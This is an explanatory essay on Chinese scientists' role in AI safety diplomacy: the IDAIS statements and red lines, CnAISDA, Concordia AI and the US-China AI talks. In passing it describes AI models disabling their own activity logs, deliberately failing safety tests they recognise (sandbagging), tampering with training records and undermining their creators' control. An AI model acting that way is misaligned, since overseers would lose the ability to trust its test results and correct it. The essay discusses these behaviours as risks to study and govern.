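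On 25 April 2024 the centre gave Zhang's team two days to leave the laboratory, and on 28 April it locked the doors. Zhang slept outside in protest. The centre said it was renovating for safety reasons and had offered his team other rooms. Its director blamed Zhang for refusing to leave after his agreement had ended. Zhang called the renovation explanation "nonsense", and his team said the new rooms were unsafe for storing unknown pathogens. After an outcry on Chinese social media and in the foreign press, the centre let the team back in temporarily.

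Holmes believes that all of this stems from the release, and that Zhang has been "slowly crushed". Neither Zhang nor his students made that connection during the protest. Think Global Health also points to the disputed contract, the new director, Zhang's blunt manner and his research into the origins of COVID-19, a subject on which the government had restricted publication. The lost partnerships of January 2020 look like a response to the release. The eviction four years later probably had several causes, though Zhang's existing reputation for defying authority would have made it easier for an administrator to evict him.

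### Li Wenliang's warning

Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, also raised the alarm without permission. On 30 December he and several other doctors privately sent friends and colleagues a laboratory result that showed SARS. The messages spread online. Health officials summoned Li and asked whether he realised his mistake, according to the International Bar Association's *Wuhan's whistleblowers*. Within days the police made him sign a statement calling his warning "illegal behavior", according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. He caught the virus from a patient and died in early February.

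Li was right about the danger, but the laboratory test had given a false positive for SARS, a relative of the new virus. This small error made it easier for the police to treat his message as a rumour. People who read the message also could not check the result themselves.

### Why the release worked

Zhang's sequence required much less trust than the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, because any laboratory with a sample from a patient could compare its own sequence with his, as Supaporn did. The Americans who heard the Soviet account had no similar way to check it.

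Publishing the genome required one person abroad who understood its importance. Ren's and Zhang's uploads both sat in a queue at GenBank, which receives thousands of routine sequences a day, and nobody there was looking for a new coronavirus. Holmes knew what the file was and where other virologists would see it. He could also vouch for its source because he had worked with Zhang for eight years.

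Once other researchers had downloaded the genome, Chinese officials could not take it back. The government was better off joining in, and it later presented the release as evidence of its own openness. Joining in was fairly easy because the government had already admitted that there was a new coronavirus. It has resisted openness about the virus's origins for longer. Chinese researchers posted genetic data from the Wuhan market and then removed them. A former China CDC official told the Associated Press that the head of the agency's virus institute had to retire because the data were released.

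### Which AI hazards fit in a file

An AI researcher could send similar evidence about an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a researcher in China finds that such a model switches off its own activity log during a certain task. The researcher could send a colleague abroad the model's version, the exact instructions and settings, and how often the log was switched off, say in 37 of 100 runs. The colleague can repeat the runs and should get a similar count, without trusting the researcher or the company. Other people will still have copies of the model even if the company takes it off its website.

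Publishing such evidence can do more harm than publishing the genome did. If the finding is a way to make the model explain how to build a weapon, publishing it also helps anyone who wants to build one. The colleague may then have to warn the developer privately first, which gives the developer and its government time to suppress the finding.

If a model runs only on a company's servers, outsiders can repeat the test until the company changes or withdraws that version. After that, they have only saved transcripts, which the company can dispute.

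An incident inside a company is much harder to prove. If an unreleased model tampered with its training records, the evidence would be in internal logs and the memories of a few employees. Outsiders could not rerun the events, and the company could call a leaked log a forgery. A complete log might also expose trade secrets and identify the person who leaked it, which is a serious risk for Chinese AI researchers, who already face limits on travel and disclosure. Foreigners would have to judge the source's honesty, as the British did with the Soviet biological weapons defector Vladimir Pasechnik. An employee might instead reproduce the behaviour in a small open model and publish the result. Other developers would then know what to look for, but they would have no proof that anything had happened at the company.

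## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese scientists who warn foreigners about AI mostly do so more openly than Zhang Yongzhen did when he released the SARS-CoV-2 genome. They sign joint statements with Western colleagues, and some then present the text to Chinese officials. The best-known statements come from a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first meeting was in October 2023 and the fifth was in April 2026.

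Supporters present the dialogues as a new Pugwash. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, starts from the Russell–Einstein manifesto and credits Pugwash with influencing treaties on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, missile defence, and chemical and biological weapons. He gives Pugwash about as much credit as Mikhail Millionshchikov did in the list he drew up for the Soviet Academy in 1972. Gardels also co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting he describes. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 made a more careful comparison, crediting scientists and governments together with helping to avert nuclear war.

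### Conveners, money and drafting

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the statements from the second one on.

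The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation, runs the meetings. It started inside FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Its director, Fynn Heide, had studied earlier exchanges of this kind and co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers that draws on research about track two diplomacy. The guide came out on the same day as the first IDAIS statement.

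Much of the known funding is American. Open Philanthropy, a funder that works on risks from advanced AI, recommended two grants to the Forum totalling $1,167,513, according to its partner foundation, Good Ventures. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026. The Forum has worked in China with the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. These hosts probably helped the foreign guests meet officials.

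The participants usually agree on a statement before showing it to policymakers. In Venice in September 2024, they spent the first half of the event on the text, then presented it to a group that included former heads of state (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)). Pugwash also published joint findings, but did not disclose who had said what. IDAIS publishes the signatories' names, which makes it harder for them to disown the text later and gives each of them a reason to object to any sentence that might cause trouble at home.

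### What each statement added

The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre CHAI, gives their statement in English and Chinese. The group wanted governments to register every AI model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also proposed red lines, without saying where these should be, and wanted any AI system that crossed one shut down at once, along with all its copies.

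The Beijing meeting supplied a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

- Replication or improvement. An AI system should need a person's express permission and help before it can copy or upgrade itself.
- Power-seeking. No system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- Weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
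- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The red line on deception protects the other red lines by keeping safety tests reliable. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and the model recognises the test and fails on purpose. The developer will conclude that the model is safe, and the model's results on all other tests become doubtful too.

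As worded, the line on power-seeking covers what a system does, but the one on cyberattacks covers what it can do, so a capable model could cross it without attacking anyone. A company does not cross the line on self-improvement if it approves and assists its model's work on a better successor, however fast the work goes.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from benefiting and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. If a Chinese company prevents an AI system from escaping human control, Americans are safer too and pay nothing for it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the expense to others, which an agreement could correct.

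They made three proposals. National authorities would agree on how to report AI incidents and respond to emergencies. Researchers would develop ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI systems without learning the models' secrets. Developers would have to prove more about a model's safety as the model became more dangerous. For example, if the red line is a model that can copy itself without help, an early-warning threshold might be a model that completes half the necessary steps. Developers would do only limited testing until a model reached the threshold, and would then have to submit a "safety case", an analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe.

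The demand about research budgets weakened in the process. In the version of the Venice text that Gardels printed, new safety funds would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. The archived version contains only the phrase "a significant fraction".

Participants at the Shanghai meeting on 22–25 July 2025 wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, according to IDAIS. Participants had previously described loss of control mainly as a future danger. They also asked for monitoring before and after release, an international body to help verify red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, found that much of this repeated earlier statements and that the claim about existing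 systems was the main change.

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was about misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints its full statement. The signatories expected criminals and terrorists with few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and warned that AI help with biological weapons was following more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular duty to coordinate. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in law, on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. Delay matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

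The London text does not use the phrase "red lines", although one of the lines drawn in Beijing was by then clearly at risk, if not already crossed. In 2024 the scientists had said that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In 2026 they wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. They proposed restricting access and giving defenders a head start, rather than shutting the systems down, which the Oxford statement would have required for a crossed line. Their proposal is more practical, and easier for both governments to accept, since neither wants terrorists to have these tools. It also requires less of the governments and companies that build them.

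### Who signed for China

Only four of the 19 Oxford signatories worked in China, but at least 13 Chinese participants signed in Beijing five months later. The table lists the signatories of the first four statements who had the closest ties to the government or to Chinese AI developers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes most of the official positions.

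| Signatory | Position | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xue Lan | Adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Member of a national committee on AI governance | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Wei Kai, Hu Naying | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, under the industry ministry | Shanghai |
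| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI | Beijing |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI | Venice |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun | Shanghai |

Chinese developers have therefore taken part, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent appears on these lists. American companies are hardly better represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, who advised Elon Musk's xAI, signed in Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed.

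Some people attended without signing, as far as the published lists show. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, met the scientists on the second day in Beijing, as did senior officials, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting, which the laboratory co-hosted. Two of his researchers signed, but he is not listed. The lists may have gaps, and people can have many reasons for not signing. A signature also doesn't prove attendance. Hinton signed the Beijing statement in 2024, but Concordia AI believes that he first visited China in 2025.

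No serving minister signed any of the four statements. Like the Soviet group at Pugwash, the Chinese group includes several members who can speak to the leadership and would know what it might accept. But they also signed proposals their government had not adopted. In Beijing they proposed that countries should lose access to world markets unless an international audit found their AI rules strict enough. A government that only wanted good publicity would hardly have needed this proposal. Yao has also been blunt at home. At a state-backed conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

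### Where the ideas went

The best evidence of influence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a framework, written with Concordia AI, for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The framework sets red lines and early-warning levels for self-replication, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. These correspond to four of the five Beijing lines. The fifth, power-seeking, has no heading of its own, and the framework adds manipulation of people and collusion between AI systems. Researchers then tested 18 leading models against the framework.

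The people involved connect the framework to the dialogues. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, which proposed early-warning thresholds. At a 2024 intergovernmental summit in Seoul, Concordia AI had cited the Beijing meeting when urging countries to agree on red lines. But Western companies were already using similar thresholds in their own safety policies, and the Venice signatories wrote that they were building on these, so the dialogues were probably one of several sources for the framework.

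Tang Jie, Concordia AI's founder Brian Tse and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave had all signed IDAIS statements. The *Individual Signatories* list of a later petition, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, also includes them among its initial signatories. The phrase "red lines" had by then spread well beyond the IDAIS meetings, though partly through the same people.

The phrase "global public good" is harder to trace. The Oxford group used it in English in October 2023, but the Chinese text called AI safety only a "common interest" of the world. In July 2024 Xue Lan led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a global public good. Two months later the Venice statement used the phrase as its headline, and its Chinese version used the standard economic term. Xue signed that statement, so he may have brought the idea back to a group that had earlier used it in passing.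 Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI should be an "international public good", but he was talking about sharing the technology with poorer countries, and it is unclear where he got the phrase.

Chinese leaders also talk about keeping AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping calling in 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". The dialogues cannot have introduced this idea, because ethical norms published by China's science ministry in 2021 already called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue chaired the advisory body that wrote those norms.

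The Oxford statement had little chance of influencing the Bletchley Declaration, in which China, the United States and other governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The scientists published the statement the day before the summit opened in November 2023, when diplomats would already have settled most of the declaration's wording.

Ya-Qin Zhang said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in making policy. He was well placed to know, but he was praising a series he had helped found. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits the Oxford and Beijing statements with informing official negotiations. Neither Zhang nor the report cites a document that shows an official taking a proposal from a statement. Historians eventually found such documents in Moscow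 for the Soviet case, but any that exist in China are still closed.

### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

Some of the same scientists have worked together on two projects that ask less of governments than the IDAIS statements do. In 2025 Singapore's government brought researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* aims to identify areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable". Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang co-wrote it with Bengio, Russell and others, and other Tsinghua researchers took part. It covers how to assess a model's risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control them after release. Scientists from rival countries can sign a research agenda more easily than a call for audits, because an agenda does not require any company to stop or disclose anything.

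The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. The British government asked Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on frontier AI's capabilities and risks, to give governments an agreed starting point. Singer and colleagues note that Zeng Yi sat on the expert panel for the first full edition, in January 2025, that Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser, and that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists both Yao and Zhang, and Ng also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

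More than 30 countries backed the 2026 edition, published on 3 February (Fattahi, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The United States declined to back it. American scientists could still contribute, and their government's refusal does not weaken the evidence. But the report was meant to give governments a common set of facts, and it serves that purpose less well without the backing of the country with the most advanced AI companies. The report also describes the danger behind the Beijing line on deception, finding that models have begun to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

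### Professors without laboratories

The most obvious weakness of the dialogues is that their leading figures do not run the laboratories that build frontier AI. Hinton and Yao are in their late seventies, and most of the other prominent signatories are professors. The Soviet members of Pugwash advised the government that commanded the missile forces, even though they did not command them themselves. Today companies make many of the important decisions about AI, and their executives can ignore a professor whom a minister might listen to.

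Gardels replies that distance from the laboratories is an advantage. He argues that companies and security officials have taken charge of AI's development, and that only "disinterested scientists" who understand the technology from the inside have the moral weight to restrain them. That describes Hinton better than it describes the whole group, since some signatories help run AI companies. Those signatories may be more useful, because Zhang Peng, unlike Hinton, could change what Zhipu does.

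Famous scientists can get meetings with senior officials. On 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary, with Yao also present, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Chen belongs to the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials. Hinton also met a vice minister of science that week. The official summaries mention safety only in general terms, so it is unclear whether either official heard anything new. The organisers reported that officials in Beijing had "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines in 2024, but did not name the officials or describe any commitments they had made.

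Critics have also complained about the wording. Futurism objected that the Venice statement was vague about the risks themselves. The Beijing red lines have a similar problem, since lawyers could disagree about whether a given increase in power is "undue" or normal business growth. The signatories acknowledged some of these problems when they called the list incomplete and asked for tests that would let developers measure each line. In Venice they proposed the thresholds. The London statement is much more concrete, with separate measures for closed and open-weight models, but it deals mainly with misuse and mentions loss of control only briefly.

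The complaint about follow-up is harder to answer. The London signatories wrote that they had warned of this situation before, but did not say which of their earlier recommendations had been carried out. Some work has continued elsewhere. In July 2025, for example, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua centres and Western institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination, subjects close to the emergency plans proposed in Venice.

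The central figures on both sides of IDAIS already agreed about the danger, which is another difference from Pugwash that Gardels's comparison leaves out. Five months before the first meeting, Zeng Yi had signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. At Pugwash, American physicists had to persuade Soviet colleagues who at first doubted that missile defence was dangerous. The people who still need persuading about AI are officials and company executives, and most of them see the IDAIS text only once it is finished.

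Paul Doty's study group changed minds partly because the same few people kept meeting between the big conferences. The four founders of IDAIS have likewise returned repeatedly, and all four attended the London meeting in 2026. The Safe AI Forum also maintains contact between meetings. A month before London, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a seminar with Yao and his colleagues (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). This gives the scientists more time together, but Kai-Fu Lee and the officials in Beijing joined only for the second day.

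## China's AI safety organisations and their access to the state

The Chinese scientists who sign joint warnings with foreign colleagues also advise ministries, run laboratories and draft rules at home, which gives them more chances to influence policy than the warnings do. By late 2026, official Chinese documents used much of the scientists' language about AI escaping human control, and the White House had announced a channel for the American and Chinese governments to tell each other about AI incidents. It is harder to show that the scientists were responsible for either development.

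### Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen

Fu Ying was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry. She now runs Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles stating that AI should be safe and controllable. Now that she has left the ministry, she can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not, but foreigners cannot tell which of these ideas officials approved beforehand.

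Andrew Yao's standing comes from science. Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter in 2024, and graduates of the Yao Class, his elite undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. But praise for his scientific work is not evidence that Xi takes Yao's advice on AI risk.

Xue Lan is closest to the everyday work of government. He advises the State Council, chairs the body that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, and leads a Tsinghua institute that recommends AI rules to Chinese policymakers.

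Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that both builds and tests AI models. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists him among the Chinese scientists who have said most about safety but received less attention in the West. His laboratory promotes the AI-45° Law, which holds that capability and safety should improve together. The name refers to a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, where balanced progress follows a line at 45 degrees. A developer whose model has advanced more in capability than in safety can return to the line by improving safety or by holding back capability, so the principle does not oblige anyone to slow down.

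None of the four holds an office like Zhu Guangya's in the nuclear weapons programme, so they need officials to take up their suggestions. According to Singer and colleagues, academics are often a main route by which policy ideas reach the Chinese leadership. But university presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities tend to follow national ones.

### How China got an AI safety institute

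In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to remarks by Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk. A month later the Communist Party's Central Committee set the goal of creating "an AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not specify which risks it meant.

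Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. The government avoided choosing a winner. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, brought the main contenders into a single network. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Xue's institute and the Shanghai institute where Yao is dean co-hosted the launch. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

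Fu Ying does not appear on the association's website, but she announced the association in Paris and wrote in the South China Morning Post that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find her claim credible but could not establish which ministry gave the support. They suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, as one possibility.

The association can represent China in meetings with other countries' institutes, which is a change for a government that usually prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations. It can also advise officials. A document from the launch called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Fu and Xue had signed a proposal for such thresholds at the scientists' dialogue in Venice five months earlier. This is one of the clearer cases of a body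 backed by the Chinese government taking up an idea from the joint statements.

The association does not appear to test models itself, and Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Several of the association's members do test models, for example to see whether they will help a user make dangerous chemicals, but outsiders often cannot judge how good these tests are. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* also questioned the association's role at home and its ability to test models.

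The association seems to have been built for foreigners. Its website seemed to exist only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Even as a contact point, it has a drawback for Americans because the US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Other countries have been freer to deal with the members. Singapore, for instance, has worked with BAAI to test models for weaknesses.

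### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organisation in Beijing, is further from the state than any of these bodies. It calls itself a social enterprise. Chinese law has no separate category for social enterprises, so they register as ordinary companies or non-profits. Concordia therefore has no official rank and no authority to speak for the government. The source of its money would matter to both governments, because China closely monitors groups with foreign funding and the United States would discount safety findings that the Chinese state had paid for.

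Concordia is heard mainly because it is useful to people with better access. It wrote the July 2025 risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its staff contributed to the report on the tests that followed, which covered seven kinds of risk, according to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Tse. In July 2026 it held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with speakers including Zhou, Xue and Yoshua Bengio. It also explains Chinese policy to foreigners in fluent English, through a newsletter that many of them rely on. But it has no protection if its partners or the authorities decide it has become a nuisance.

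### Safety ideas in pledges, frameworks and speeches

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would take action. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, though 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry then issued a Chinese set of commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

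The Chinese pledge therefore reached companies that the international dialogues had missed, but it is less clear how those companies keep it. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but does not publish the results, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator, supervises a national standards committee known as TC260. The committee updates its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework every year. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that AI could sharply reduce demand for traditional labour. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, welcomed the warning about open-source models but found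 the remedy weak, because the committee only recommended better assessment of how security flaws spread between models.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. By then, SCSP reports, the regulator's framework recognised the risk of losing control of AI and the danger AI poses in biology. The regulator had also raised both subjects earlier that month, according to the headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. This was a change of emphasis. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #24*, had described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the possibility of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

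China's top leadership took up AI safety in 2025. In February the Politburo held a study session on public safety at which Xi made AI safety part of national security, along with disaster prevention, food safety and other matters. In April it held a session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time, and Concordia listed his contribution among the event's key developments on AI safety. That year he called for measures to prevent loss of control, a position close to what the scientists had been saying since 2023.

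### Whether the scientists put the ideas there

The evidence is strongest for the company pledges. The Chinese version followed an international one, contained similar promises, and went through an alliance linked to a research body that belongs to CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues describe the pledges as a foreign idea that China adopted in its own form, without a treaty. Some people, above all Xue, appear at several stages.

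When Trump visited China in May 2026, an old and respected foreign policy think tank that Chinese officials take seriously, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, published an essay on AI risk. It argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay, which cited the International AI Safety Report and so took arguments from a joint scientific review. The essay also pointed to Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, so the think tank may have been responding as much to events as to scientists.

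The party also had its own reasons to want AI under control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security, and warned that hostile forces could use fake recordings and automated accounts to cause unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, tighter management of data and more Chinese technology. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the same official document can satisfy scientists worried about a model escaping human control and censors worried about what it will say. SCSP asks whose control Xi has in mind when he calls for human control of AI.

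Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a different reason for scepticism. It finds that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely but that many of their discussions seem to have little effect on policy. In its account, the regulator has become cautious about new binding laws and keeps its influence through the standards committee.

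The scientists probably supplied some of the technical content, such as thresholds and specific tests, to officials who already wanted controllable technology. That would be a smaller achievement than changing the leadership's mind about a danger. It could still matter, because an official who wants AI "under control" needs someone to define what that means. As with the joint statements, though, nobody has produced a document that proves the scientists' contribution.

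### Concordia's visit to OpenAI

In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on how China approaches AI safety. On the same tour Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended a private AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the UN General Assembly. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Google DeepMind had also joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Maxwell relies on reporting by Politico.

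Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks, and whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same.

Concordia is well placed to answer the first question because it works with Chinese laboratories, tests their models and knows many of the people involved. An OpenAI employee who believes nobody in China cares about safety could learn something from Concordia that would change an argument inside the company.

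Nobody at Concordia could commit China to an answer on the second, and the Chinese and US governments had both just publicly rejected the idea it was discussing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a coordinated slowdown. In September China's foreign ministry dismissed his proposal as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Before meeting Xi that month, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

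An equal slowdown would also affect the two countries differently. If the best American models were six months ahead and both countries stopped for a year, the Americans would still be six months ahead at the end, and China would have lost a year in which it might have caught up. Zhu Guangya made a similar complaint about the 1963 nuclear test ban. Chinese leaders would therefore agree only if they feared advanced AI more than staying behind, or got something else in return. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks for Washington, has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead, which is unlikely to make the offer more attractive to China.

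The conversation was still worth having because each group could get a more accurate idea of what the other might accept. Concordia can find out which limits Chinese researchers would consider fair and how they might check American compliance, long before any diplomat has permission to ask. OpenAI's staff do not make policy either, but their chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that the company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Any further result depends on people who did not take part in the conversation.

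Such visits also carry some political risk for the hosts. By the time this one became public, in November, the United States and nine allies had signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China. The administration was discussing whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican members of Congress had reportedly begun investigating that use.

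### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The Biden administration had to push to get AI onto the agenda. One of its former officials told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was reluctant at first, partly because it resented US export controls on chips. Beijing became more willing when it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead, and that it had little to lose by talking. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks.

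| Date and place | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | American technology officials and Chinese diplomats | No joint agreement |
| May 2026, China | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start government talks on AI |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | American proposal to notify each other of AI incidents |
| 24 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Regular dialogue and an incident channel, according to the White House |
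| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent |

The Geneva delegations were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts led by a White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, and a State Department official, Seth Center, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans wanted a detailed discussion of the most extreme risks. The Chinese officials wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The American experts had no counterparts with whom they could discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Scientists such as Zhou's staff would have been more suitable.

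Later in 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia credits the Geneva meeting with this statement, while Carnegie thinks the meeting achieved no meaningful progress. The statement was short and required no public change from either government. Even so, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

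The two countries agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026. The foreign ministry's statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), was only a few lines long and set no agenda. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington had suggested a broader purpose, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

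After Bessent met He Lifeng in New York that September, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) and some other reports repeated this claim. It overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva, which a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai counts as the first round. The New York talks were the first under the Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described them beforehand.

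In New York, the United States proposed that it and China alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Days later, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident.

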